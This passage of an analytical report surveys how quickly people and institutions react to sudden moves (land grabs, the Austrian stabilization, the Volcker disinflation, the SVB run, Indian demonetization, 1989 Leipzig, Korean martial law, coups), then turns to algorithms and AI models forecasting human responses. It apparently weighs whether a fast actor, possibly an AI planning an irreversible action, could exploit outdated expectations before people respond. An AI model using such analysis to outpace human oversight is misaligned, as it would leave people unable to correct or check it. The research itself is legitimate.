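Attackers also tend to misjudge how the victim will respond. Nikita Khrushchev's advisers warned him repeatedly that even if he placed missiles in Cuba by surprise, the American reaction would undo the gain. The Communist forces that launched the Tet offensive in South Vietnam in 1968 hoped the population would rise against the government. American analysts correctly judged that it wouldn't, so they dismissed signs of the attack.

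Hamas may have made a similar mistake. It aimed to take and hold territory between Gaza and the West Bank, and its fighters got about halfway. Wirtz passes on a reviewer's suggestion that Hamas expected Israel to respond with air strikes, because Israel had shown restraint after earlier provocations. Israel instead invaded Gaza and set out to destroy Hamas. If the reviewer is right, Hamas predicted Israel's response to a huge attack from its responses to small ones. Hamas predicted very well that the border would be weakly guarded in the first hours, but it had no data on what Israel would do in the months after an attack that large.

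### Taking a piece of land and keeping it

Most of these attackers wanted something large, and the victim had strong reason to fight for it. An actor might do better by taking something small and stopping. Political scientists call this a fait accompli, a limited gain that one side seizes in the hope that the other will accept the loss rather than fight to reverse it.

Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, explains the fait accompli with an armed robber and a rich man holding a wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet, threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over, or grab it and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) stresses that the grab neither disables nor destroys the victim. The robber keeps the gain only if the victim decides not to take it back.

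States have often used this method. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports Altman's count of 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 cases in which a public threat made another state give up territory. Of these, 82 land grabs and two successful threats came after 1945. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common after 1945 than scholars had thought, unlike attempts to conquer whole states.

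The total of 112 includes 28 cases in which the victim immediately tried to take the land back, which Altman counts as separate land grabs. That leaves 84 original seizures, and victims immediately tried to reverse at least a third of them. The other 56 weren't necessarily permanent gains, since a government can also respond later or by other means. Still, most land grabs didn't start wars, and only some of those wars were long and bloody. Island seizures led to war even less often. Altman counts 36 since 1918, or 28 without the repeats, and only one provoked a war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them.

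Altman's newer data cover 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to *Dan Altman: Taking Territory* (2026), the Dickey Center's notice of the book based on these data, miscalculated faits accomplis sparked many of the wars since 1945. This is compatible with the finding that most land grabs didn't lead to war, because if only one in ten of the 82 seizures since 1945 had, that would still be about eight wars. Altman's slides include only two armed conflicts between nuclear powers, China against the Soviet Union in 1969 and Pakistan against India in 1999, both as examples of why the fait accompli matters.

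Small seizures are safer because the victim compares what it has lost with what a war would cost. The seizing side doesn't know exactly how much loss the victim will tolerate. Suppose it thinks that this limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and that it would lose whatever it took, plus another 60, if the victim fought back. If it takes territory worth v, the chance of a fight is v/100, and the expected gain is:

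expected gain = v × (1 − v/100) − 60 × v/100

With these invented numbers, the best choice is to take 20, which carries a 20% chance of a fight and an expected gain of 4. The expected loss is 5 from taking 50 and 32 from taking 80. If a fight brought no extra losses, the best choice would be 50, so the more the seizing side fears war, the less it should take. The formula doesn't include how quickly it acts. Speed may get its troops into the territory before anyone can block them, but it doesn't change what the land is worth to the victim.

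A patient actor could try to take 20 several times. The National Interest describes Chinese gains in the South China Sea as small steps of this kind against Vietnam and the Philippines, which together could give China control of the region. Such a plan is like the slow push in Leeper and Zha's model. After two or three seizures, the victim is deciding whether to expect another next year, and it may fight over a reef that it would once have given up.

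Rates of war are also low partly because governments choose their targets carefully. They mostly seize what they think the other side will let go, so the record doesn't show that victims would tolerate every small seizure. Altman recommends stationing troops as tripwires on territory a country wants to protect, so that an attacker can't take the land without attacking them. A few soldiers can't win a battle, but they make it harder for their government to accept losing the land.

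Russia's actions in Ukraine show how much the size of the aim matters. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and Ukraine didn't go to war to recover it. The National Interest's article, published four years before the full invasion, said Ukraine would almost certainly have fought if Russia had tried to take Kyiv. Ukraine did fight when Russia tried to take Kyiv in 2022.

Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands is the only island grab in Altman's data that led to war. Argentine troops landed on April 2, 1982, and overcame the small British garrison the same day. Argentina's military government expected Britain to accept the loss of remote islands with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants. Earlier island seizures made this a reasonable guess. But the inhabitants considered themselves British, and the landing had humiliated the government in London. Britain sent a fleet within days, and the Argentine forces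 surrendered on June 14. Argentina was right that the garrison couldn't stop the landing but wrong about what Britain would do afterwards. A faster landing wouldn't have helped, because Britain had more than two months to take the islands back.

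## Historical cases of sudden collective change

Britain needed ten weeks to retake the Falklands, partly because its fleet had to sail the length of the Atlantic. Civilians usually don't have to move nearly as much to change their behavior. Whole populations have occasionally dropped a settled habit within weeks or days, and in one recent case within hours, though surveys of forecasts suggest that people take months to revise their expectations.

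### How Austria's inflation stopped

In the years after the First World War, the Austrian government typically collected less than half of what it spent, and it printed money to cover the gap. Retail prices rose 110-fold between January 1921 and August 1922. Austrians learned to hold as little of their currency, the crown, as they could. They bought goods or foreign money instead, even after the government made foreign money difficult or illegal to hold.

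Prices stopped rising within about a month. Sargent (1982), in *The Ends of Four Big Inflations*, gives the monthly figures for 1922:

| Month | Crowns per US dollar | Retail prices (January 1921 = 100) | Change in prices from previous month | Notes in circulation (trillion crowns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18,900 | 3,431 | +69% | 0.55 |
| July | 42,350 | 4,830 | +41% | 0.79 |
| August | 77,300 | 11,046 | +129% | 1.35 |
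| September | 74,210 | 20,090 | +82% | 2.28 |
| October | 73,550 | 18,567 | −8% | 2.97 |
| November | 71,400 | 17,681 | −5% | 3.42 |
| December | 70,925 | 17,409 | −2% | 4.08 |

News that the Council of the League of Nations would negotiate seriously about rescuing Austria's finances stopped the crown's fall on August 25, nearly two weeks before the Austrian chancellor formally put the case to the Council. Prices turned about three weeks after the crown did. Governments signed the agreements on October 2. Austria got a large international loan and in return promised to set up an independent central bank, stop printing money to cover deficits, and accept a League commissioner who would check that it kept its promises.

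The printing presses were still running, and the quantity of notes tripled between August and December 1922. From January 1921 to August 1922, prices had risen almost three times as much as the quantity of notes, so an economist who had fitted a rule to those months would have expected prices to at least triple by December. Instead they rose by 82% in September and then fell.

Sargent argues that people were responding to a new regime. The old notes were backed only by government debt that nobody expected taxes to repay. Under the new rules, the central bank had to hold gold, foreign currency or sound commercial loans to back any further notes. Once Austrians expected the crown to keep its value, they wanted to hold it again, and they brought their foreign money out of hiding. The new central bank's stock of foreign currency grew from 1.1 trillion crowns at the end of January 1923 to 3.8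 trillion at the end of December.

Austrians revised their expectations as soon as they heard that the government was likely to change its conduct, before it had done so. For anyone hoping to exploit old expectations, this is worse than a quick response after the change.

Critics have objected mainly to Sargent's claim that the change did little economic harm. The number of Austrians drawing unemployment benefits rose from 8,700 in December 1921 to 167,000 in March 1923, then fell to 76,000 by November. Sargent could not tell how much of this unemployment was due to the end of inflation and how much to the breakup of the Habsburg empire. In *Terminating Hyperinflation in the Dismembered Habsburg Monarchy*, Wicker (1986) estimated that monthly unemployment rates peaked at 7% in Austria, at least 12% in Hungary and nearly 13% in Poland. He concluded that ending the inflations significantly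 affected employment.

Garber (1981), in *Transition from Inflation to Price Stability*, raises a different objection about Germany, where large losses of output and jobs began a year and a half after the reform of November 1923. Germans fully believed in stable prices by then, so doubt can't explain the losses. Garber blames the inflation, which had subsidized heavy industry. When the subsidy ended, workers and capital had to move to other industries, and he thinks they were still moving when the Great Depression arrived. People can change their expectations in weeks and still need years to move the workers and capital they had committed under the old ones.

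### The slow American disinflation

The United States was fighting a much milder inflation when Sargent wrote, and a public change of policy there failed to convince people for years. Paul Volcker took over the Federal Reserve in August 1979, when inflation was about 9%. Federal Reserve History's *Volcker's Announcement of Anti-Inflation Measures* recounts that he called a rare press conference on the evening of Saturday, October 6, to announce that, after an unscheduled policy meeting, the Fed would now concentrate on restraining the money supply, even if interest rates rose sharply.

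A few weeks earlier, an unnamed Treasury official had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Fed would have to cut interest rates once unemployment reached 7%. The forecast was based on the 1970s, when the Fed had switched between fighting inflation and fighting unemployment. It proved right in 1980, when a recession began, unemployment climbed to about 7.5%, and the Fed eased its policy. Late that year the Fed tightened again, letting its main interest rate approach 20%, and this time it did not back down. According to Sablik's *Recession of 1981-82*, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds rose from about 11% in October 1980 to more than 15% a year later, possibly because investors expected the Fed to ease again.

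Goodfriend and King (2005), in *The Incredible Volcker Disinflation*, point out that the ten-year bond rate rose from around 13% to over 14% between early 1981 and the middle of 1982, even as inflation fell from over 10% to under 6%. They take this to mean that investors, who had money at stake and could see the latest figures, still expected high inflation to return.

Their model shows how such doubts can cause a recession:

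inflation now = expected inflation next quarter + h × (output − capacity)

Capacity is what the economy would produce if all prices were flexible, and h measures how much strong demand pushes prices up. The Fed lowers inflation from 10% to 4% in ten equal quarterly steps. For the first year, nobody believes the Fed will continue. After that, belief grows steadily over three years. People who expect the plan to fail think inflation will go straight back to 10%.

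After eight quarters, inflation is 5.2% and the plan calls for 4.6% in the next quarter. People think the plan has a one-third chance of continuing and that inflation will be 10% if it doesn't, so they expect inflation of ⅓ × 4.6 + ⅔ × 10, or 8.2%. Firms that expect this want to raise their prices now. To keep inflation at 5.2%, output has to fall far enough below capacity to lower inflation by three points. If everyone believed in the plan, they would expect 4.6%, and the Fed wouldn't need a recession.

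Goodfriend and King's model assumes that doubt causes the whole loss of output, so it can't show that doubt was the only cause. The bond rates are better evidence. The actual loss totaled about 20% of one year's output, well below the 36% to 108% implied by the models economists used in 1978. Unemployment nevertheless reached nearly 11% in late 1982. By October of that year, three years after Volcker's announcement, inflation was down to 5% and long-term interest rates had started to fall.

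Foreign governments offering Austria a loan could insist on conditions, whereas Americans had watched the Federal Reserve give up several times. A record of false starts can therefore give an actor a long time before people believe it has changed, much as repeated false alarms protect an army preparing to attack. This delay didn't help the Fed, which needed people to believe it.

### One day at Silicon Valley Bank

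Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invested in them. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Even so, most customers left their money in the bank until March 2023.

| Date | What happened | Withdrawals |
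|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, March 8 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds and a plan to raise $2.25 billion | The run has not yet begun |
| Thursday, March 9 | Depositors run | Over $40 billion, about 25% of deposits |
| Friday, March 10 | The Californian regulator closes the bank in the morning | The bank expected over $100 billion more, about 62% of deposits |
| Sunday, March 12 | The US government guarantees all deposits at the bank | |

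The bank meant the announcement to show that it was putting its finances in order. Barr (2023), in *Bank Oversight*, told the Senate that the bank had planned to raise the new capital during the following week. Its depositors reacted within about a day, before it could raise the money.

An uninsured depositor has little reason to wait. Suppose that moving its deposit would cost a company 0.1% of the balance, counting inconvenience and lost interest, while being caught in a failed bank would cost it 10%. The company should leave if it thinks the chance of failure is above 1%. That chance depends mostly on whether other depositors leave, so even a company that still thinks the bank's bonds are sound should withdraw its money if it expects others to.

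The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) uses figures from earlier runs to dispute the claim that smartphones explain the speed of the run.

| Bank | Start of run | Share of deposits insured | Share lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 16 days |
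| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 19 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 6% | 25% | 1 day |
| First Republic | March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 7 to 14 days |

Continental Illinois is the most useful comparison with Silicon Valley Bank, because almost as few of its deposits were insured. Large companies could already move money electronically by the late 1970s, and officials at the time described the run on Continental as electronic and extremely fast. Yet depositors took ten days to withdraw a share of deposits only slightly larger than Silicon Valley Bank lost in one day. Continental's corporate customers came from many industries, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's knew one another and shared investors, who reportedly advised them to withdraw. The St. Louis Fed article attributes most of the difference to these connections, and estimates that newer technology speeds up smaller depositors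 by a few hours or a day or two. There are too few runs to separate the effects of connections and technology precisely, but the article's conclusion fits the theory of coordination, in which the slow part is finding out what everyone else will do.

### India's canceled banknotes

A government can also try to surprise an entire population. At 8:15 pm on November 8, 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced on television that all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up 86% of the country's cash. People could deposit the old notes in banks until the end of December and, at first, exchange small amounts for new ones. One aim was to destroy wealth hidden from the tax authorities, on the theory that its owners wouldn't dare take it to a bank.

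The surprise worked, leaving people less than four hours to spend the old notes normally. But Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues explain in *Cash and the Economy* that, to keep the plan secret, the government had not printed many new notes in advance, so the amount of usable cash fell by 75% overnight. The shortage reduced economic growth that quarter by at least two percentage points.

Banks had received 69% of the old notes by the end of November, 87% by December 15 and 97% by the end of December. The central bank's final count, which Business Today (2018) reported, was 15.31 trillion rupees out of 15.41 trillion, or 99.3%. The government's attorney general had told the Deccan Chronicle that he expected 3 to 4 trillion rupees never to come back, but the missing notes were worth about 3% of that.

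Holders of illicit cash found other ways to get it into the banks. *What Happened after India Eliminated Cash*, in strategy+business, cites press reports that wealthy people sold their notes at a discount to intermediaries, who deposited them through other people's accounts. Meanwhile, the central bank kept changing the rules. *The Great Indian Demonetization* (Lahiri, 2019) counts 57 official circulars between November 9 and December 31. Each person's daily limit for exchanging old cash at a bank counter rose from 4,000 rupees to 4,500, then fell to 2,000, and these exchanges ended on November 24.

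Ordinary people also adapted. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared districts that received many new notes with districts that received few. The two groups differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of cash replaced, but by only about 4 in economic output. Where cash was scarce, people paid with cards and phone apps, and some may have persuaded shopkeepers to give credit or accept old notes.

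Within hours, the government had stopped people from spending the old notes, but the gain depended on what they did over the next seven weeks, when they could still deposit them. The government couldn't shorten that period much, because hundreds of millions of honest people also had to hand in their notes.

Better use of past data would have helped the planners. India had canceled large notes twice before, and people returned 94% of them in 1946 and 86% in 1978. A few hours before Modi's speech, the central bank's board warned that most people don't keep undeclared wealth in cash. Lahiri calculates that even if 10 to 15% of the notes had not been returned, the government would have caught only 2 to 3% of the country's undeclared wealth. The old pattern largely held, although the planners had assumed that people would behave differently this time.

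### East Germany in 1989

Depositors and note holders had money to lose and could act alone, but a person who protests against a dictatorship risks prison and achieves very little unless many others join in. For decades most East Germans voted for the official candidates, attended official parades and kept their complaints to themselves.

In September 1989, Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands left for the West. In Leipzig, a few thousand people joined a Monday protest on September 25. The crowds grew to about 70,000 on October 9 and several hundred thousand by early November (all these counts are rough). The Berlin Wall opened on November 9, less than seven weeks after the September 25 protest.

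The economist Timur Kuran explained the suddenness in *Now Out of Never* (1991). He argued that people in a dictatorship hide what they want, and that each has a private threshold, the share of people who must be protesting openly before that person will join. In his example, ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. Only the first person protests, because one protester is 10% of the group and the next two people need 20%. If the second person's threshold falls to 10%, that person joins. Two protesters make 20%, which brings in the third, and this continues until nine of the ten are protesting.

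Nobody outside the group could have seen the difference beforehand, because in both versions one person was protesting and nine were quiet. Even the quiet people couldn't have predicted what would follow, since each knew only their own threshold. In a survey that Kuran cites, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5% said they had expected it.

Nobody can measure the thresholds in Kuran's theory in advance, so almost any outcome fits it afterwards. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann proposed a mechanism that is easier to check in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), a study of the Leipzig protests. Because protesting was dangerous, people could judge how many others were unhappy by comparing the size of a protest with what they had expected. Who turned up also mattered, because people learned something new from a crowd of ordinary-looking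 families but not from a crowd of known dissidents.

In a hypothetical example, a Leipzig resident thinks there is a 30% chance that most people in the city want the government gone, and that a crowd of 70,000 is five times as likely if they do as if they don't. After seeing such a crowd, she should raise her estimate to about 68%. If she had expected 150,000 people, the same crowd might have lowered it.

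The Leipzig protest on October 9, 1989, showed everyone in the city unusually clearly that a great many people would risk protesting and that the government might not shoot. Thousands of police, soldiers and factory militia were waiting, and rumors of a massacre had circulated all day. China's army had killed protesters in Beijing only four months before. The crowd came anyway, and the troops held back.

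The last step took one evening. At about 7 pm on November 9, a party official, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly said at a televised press conference that new rules for travel to the West applied immediately. Crowds gathered at the crossing points in Berlin. The guards had no orders for this, and at about 11:30 pm the officers at one crossing gave up and opened the gates.

### South Korea's six hours of martial law

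On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea, which had been a democracy since the late 1980s. Hardly anyone expected it. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, and under the constitution a majority of its members could require him to end martial law, so to succeed he had to stop them from meeting.

| Local time (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
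| 10:27 pm | Yoon declares martial law on live television |
| 11:00 pm | A military decree bans political activity, including the Assembly's. Police are blocking its gates, and the opposition leader is livestreaming his journey there and asking the public to come |
| 11:50 pm | Helicopters start landing special forces in the Assembly's grounds |
| 12:30 am | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building, where staff have piled furniture against the doors |
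| 1:00 am | All 190 members who have reached the chamber, out of 300, vote to end martial law |
| Soon after | Soldiers begin to leave the building |
| 4:30 am | Yoon announces that he is lifting martial law |

The vote came about two and a half hours after Yoon declared martial law. His speech triggered the response by alerting the whole country at once. Many South Koreans feared martial law because the army had killed large numbers of civilians under it in the city of Gwangju in 1980. They knew to go to the Assembly because it alone could legally overturn the order. Television stations and phone networks kept working, so people at home could see that others were already at the gates.

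South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law in December 2024 might have succeeded if he had moved faster. If soldiers had held the National Assembly chamber by 11 pm, lawmakers couldn't have voted there, and the margin was perhaps half an hour. But the plan also depended on the soldiers' willingness to use force, and many were visibly reluctant. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick end of martial law to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Moving faster would have put the same troops in the building earlier, but it's harder to say whether they would have dragged lawmakers out.

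### Why coup plotters seize the radio station

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh gives an account of coups that centers on soldiers' willingness to obey. Most coups begin with a small part of the army, and the rest could crush the plotters or join them. Singh argues that most officers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to work out which side the others will take and joins it.

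Suppose a commander prefers the present government to a coup. He values the whole army backing the government at 2, the whole army backing the coup at 1, and a split army at 0. If p is the chance that the others will back the coup, joining it is worth p to him and resisting is worth 2 × (1 − p). He therefore joins when p is above two-thirds, even though he dislikes the coup, because he thinks it will win. A commander who prefers the plotters, with the payoffs reversed, joins when p is above one-third.

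Coup plotters go for the broadcasting station, which has little military value, because an announcement that the army has taken control reaches every officer at once, and each knows that the others have heard it. If the officers believe the announcement, it becomes true. Singh calls this "making a fact". He also found that coups led by the most senior officers succeed most often. Generals can summon commanders to a meeting and present the outcome as settled, while sergeants have to take over a broadcast to reach them.

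The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed in three days, although its leaders included the heads of the army, the police and the KGB. At their press conference, the self-declared acting president's hands shook on camera. State television then showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, defying them from the top of a tank. Officers who saw both broadcasts had good reason to doubt that other officers would obey the coup's leaders.

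Coups are the best examples of a small group winning by speed, but they don't support the argument that a fast actor can exploit old patterns of behavior before expectations change. Such exploitation depends on people behaving as before until the actor has finished, whereas a coup requires the army to stop obeying the government within a few hours and all together. Speed helps because the government can also broadcast, and the plotter wins by changing expectations first. This requires a good prediction of how officers will react to something most of them have never experienced.

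### Conditions that the fast cases share

| Case | Public signal | Alternative already available | Discontent or fear | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1922 | League agrees to negotiate | Bring savings back into crowns | Fear of losing savings | About a month |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Bank announces a loss | Move money to another bank | Uninsured deposits | One day |
| India, 2016 | Televised speech | Deposit notes, use other people's accounts | Fear of holding worthless notes | Three weeks for 69% of notes |
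| East Germany, 1989 | Crowds larger than expected | Leave through Hungary, join the Monday protests | Decades of hidden discontent | Under seven weeks |
| South Korea, 2024 | Televised speech | A vote in the Assembly | Memory of military rule | Two and a half hours |

In each case, people learned of the change from an event that they knew others had also seen, which gave them something close to common knowledge. They could also respond without organizing anything new, because bank accounts, Monday prayers at a Leipzig church and a constitutional vote already existed. The change took longer where people had to build the alternative first, as the German workers did in Garber's account.

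Common knowledge mattered less where one person's action could work by itself. An Indian with a suitcase of old notes needed a willing bank customer, regardless of what other holders did. Protesters and lawmakers depended almost entirely on common knowledge, because one member of the Assembly could not have ended martial law alone.

An open attack on everyone is enough to create both the public signal and the fear, but the attacker may be able to remove the alternative beforehand. Yoon tried to remove the Assembly as an alternative, while the Indian government left an alternative open.

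### Responses that were slow or never came

Researchers study these episodes because they were sudden, so the episodes are weak evidence of how often people respond quickly. After Soviet tanks put down their June 1953 uprising against the government, East Germans didn't try anything comparable for 36 years. The stopped inflations are a selected group too. *Stopping Hyperinflations Past and Present* covers four successes, in Austria, Germany, Poland and Italy, and in all but Italy at least one attempt to fix the exchange rate had already failed. James (2024), in *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe*, adds that many inflations came back after people celebrated their end too early.

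The American disinflation contrasts with the Austrian case. The signal was public, people were frightened, and they had an easy alternative, since anyone could have asked for smaller price or wage increases. They still took about three years to believe the signal, because they had seen it before and it had meant nothing.

The same people can also react slowly for a long time and then very quickly. Silicon Valley Bank's published accounts showed losses on its bonds throughout 2022. On March 1, 2023, a week before the run, 12 of the 24 stock analysts who followed the bank recommended buying its shares, 11 recommended holding, and one recommended selling. An actor who had studied the depositors that winter would have concluded that they took a year or more to react to bad news.

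## Algorithms and AI systems that adapt faster than people

Online platforms constantly update their models, so they are less likely to miss a change in people's habits than someone who studies people once and relies on the result. They can watch millions of users and retrain a model within hours, while the users may take days or weeks to change what they do. If speed lets an actor exploit old habits, these platforms should be able to do it repeatedly.

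### Why the faster side ends up following

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, studied such platforms as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader moves first, expecting the follower to see the move and make the best reply. Earlier researchers had assumed that the company running the algorithm always leads and that users respond at once. A bank, for example, adopts a rule for granting loans, and applicants respond by signing up for credit cards that improve their scores. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn gradually, and let the company choose how often to update its model.

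One proof shows that a company ends up as the leader if it updates much less often than its users, and as the follower if it updates much more often. The faster side has time to find its best reply between any two moves by the slower side, so the slower side learns to choose its moves with that reply in mind.

One of their examples is a company that retrains its spam filter every couple of hours, while spammers rewrite their emails once a week. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spammer can send fake invoices or chatty messages that look like personal mail. The invoices get past the current filter and attract 50 clicks an hour. But they are easy to recognize, so after the company retrains the filter they attract only one. The chatty messages attract five clicks an hour before and after retraining, because the company can't block them without blocking real mail.

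| Emails | Clicks in the first two hours | Clicks in a week if the filter stays the same | Clicks in a week if the company retrains it after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoices | 100 | 8,400 | 266 |
| Chatty messages | 10 | 840 | 840 |

If the filter stays in place for months, the spammer should send invoices. If the company retrains it after two hours, chatty messages bring in three times as many clicks as invoices over the week. After several such weeks, a spammer starts choosing emails that will get past the company's next filter rather than today's. This makes the spammer the leader and the company the follower, even though the company reacts far more quickly.

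Zrnic and colleagues cite Möhlmann and Zalmanson's research on Uber drivers. The platform's algorithm raises fares when few drivers are available. Groups of drivers sometimes agreed to log off together, waited for fares to jump, and then logged back on. Although the algorithm reacted faster than they could, the drivers were able to use it to their advantage because they could count on its reaction. If it had taken a day to raise fares, they would have lost a day's income, and the trick would have been much less attractive.

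Zrnic and colleagues proved that both sides do at least as well when the users lead as when the company does, and sometimes both do better, if the company uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability that something belongs to a category such as spam.

A simpler case in the same paper shows how both sides can gain. A lender predicts how reliable applicants are by multiplying a measure, such as their number of credit cards, by a weight. Applicants can inflate the measure by up to three standard deviations. The lender makes the smallest errors with a weight of 1 if the data are honest, and with a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + m²) if all applicants inflate the measure by m standard deviations. In the second case, each applicant's predicted score rises by m ÷ (1 + m²).

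| Who leads | Inflation (m) | Weight | Applicants' gain | Lender's loss from errors, beyond unavoidable noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When a lender gives a measure a fixed weight, applicants inflate the measure as much as they can. A lender who expects this gives the measure hardly any weight. Applicants who know that the lender will soon adjust the weight inflate it less, because more inflation would lead the lender to lower the weight. The example assumes that the lender can change only the weight, since a lender who could also subtract the same amount from everybody's score would cancel the inflation.

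### What changes when there is only one move

Zrnic and colleagues' results about fast companies concern averages over many rounds. In their simulations, the slower side moved 50,000 times, and the faster side updated 100 or 200 times between moves. The slower side learns how the faster side reacts by watching it. In the first week, a spammer who expects the filter to stay the same will send invoices and get 266 clicks, when chatty messages would have brought 840. So the company benefits from the spammer's outdated expectation at first, but the benefit shrinks as spammers gain experience.

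If the faster side makes a single irreversible move, the interaction doesn't repeat, and people can't learn to anticipate reactions they have never seen. The theorems therefore neither rule out the speed argument in that case nor support it. A company with a fast filter can respond to what spammers have just sent without forecasting how they will behave in a new situation, and it can fix a bad filter two hours later. Someone making an irreversible move needs such a forecast and has no chance to correct it.

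When one side's gain is always the other side's loss, a player who moves second, after seeing the other's move, does at least as well as it would by moving first. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who sees the other's hand before choosing can always win. That player wins by seeing the current move, so it doesn't need data on how people played in the past.

The theorems also assume that the company knows how often its users adapt, perhaps by inferring it from how quickly its data change. A platform with years of records may be able to measure this. An actor doing something unprecedented would have to estimate how long people will take to respond without such records.

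People facing an actor's first move may also have learned from a similar move by someone else. *Can an AI agent hit a moving target?* (Shi, 2022) simulates households that learn by trial and error how much to spend and how much money to hold. When the government sped up money supply growth, the households kept to their old habits for many periods and were worse off for it. Households adjusted sooner if they had already lived through a similar change or if they experimented more.

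### Populations that respond gradually

Computer scientists call it performative prediction when a model changes the behavior it predicts. The first studies assumed that people settle into their new behavior as soon as a company starts using the model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, dropped that assumption and let people's response depend on both the model and their previous behavior. Their version can describe groups that respond at different speeds because they have different information and resources.

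Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, give the example of a bank that finds that people with more open credit lines repay their loans more often. Once the bank starts lending on that basis, some applicants open credit lines to qualify. Because this takes them a while, the number of credit lines only gradually becomes a worse guide to who will repay.

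The bank could wait until applicants finish adapting, but Izzo and colleagues found a way to estimate the final result early. In its simplest form:

final change = immediate change ÷ (1 − share that carries over)

Suppose the average applicant opens 0.2 extra credit lines in the first month, and 80% of any change carries over from each month to the next. The extra credit lines then grow from 0.2 to 0.36 to 0.49 and eventually approach 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 1. After one month the bank has seen only a fifth of the final change, but if it knows the first month's change and the carryover rate, it can already calculate the rest.

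An actor that can forecast how people will adapt doesn't have to finish before they adapt. But the bank has to learn the two numbers by trying slightly different models and watching how applicants respond. Izzo and colleagues recommend using at least two past rounds for every adjustable setting in the model, though they suggest that fewer will do if applicants react only to something simple, such as their credit score. Their method also requires people to keep adapting in the same way, whereas Frydman and Stillwagon found that all 24 of the professional forecasters they studied changed how they revised their forecasts at some point.

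A company that only wants its model to stay accurate can keep retraining it until people's behavior stabilizes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives two conditions for this stable point: users have stopped adapting, and the model is the best one for how they now behave. But people also change for reasons unrelated to the model, so the best model can keep changing too. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extend the theory to these cases and work out when repeated retraining can keep up with the changes.

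### How well AI predicts people

These methods need data on how people respond to a particular model. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can attempt a forecast from a written description alone. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested whether they could predict study results from the plans economists registered before running their studies. It used only studies whose results came out after a model's training data ended, and the models couldn't search the web.

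The table compares forecasts on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Effects are in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, and a lower squared error is better.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect, every time | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, but the effects themselves were mostly small, about 0.2 SD by the measure used in the table's first row. Astra reduced squared error by nearly half compared with always predicting no effect. Some of the remaining error is noise in the studies. Where Vivalt could subtract that noise, the reduction was about 62%.

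The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75 to 83% of the time, and results with wider ranges were harder to predict. An AI planning an action might therefore get some warning that its forecast was unreliable.

Almost all of these studies were randomized trials. A trial changes something for some participants, such as the minimum order at an online shop, while the rest of society carries on as before, so it measures how people respond to a small change within an existing regime. Of the 39 studies that passed Vivalt's first screening, only two weren't randomized. They examined school phone bans and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with American food benefits, which are also fairly ordinary policies. The studies also had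 unusually detailed plans, which may have made them easier to forecast.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, tested a much older model, GPT-4, on 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies still unpublished when its training data ended. It was about as accurate as a group of people's combined forecasts, but consistently overestimated effect sizes. Correlations were lower for 15 megastudies, large projects that test many interventions at once, though experts' combined forecasts did no better.

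### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Researchers also use language models to imitate particular people. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a project in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

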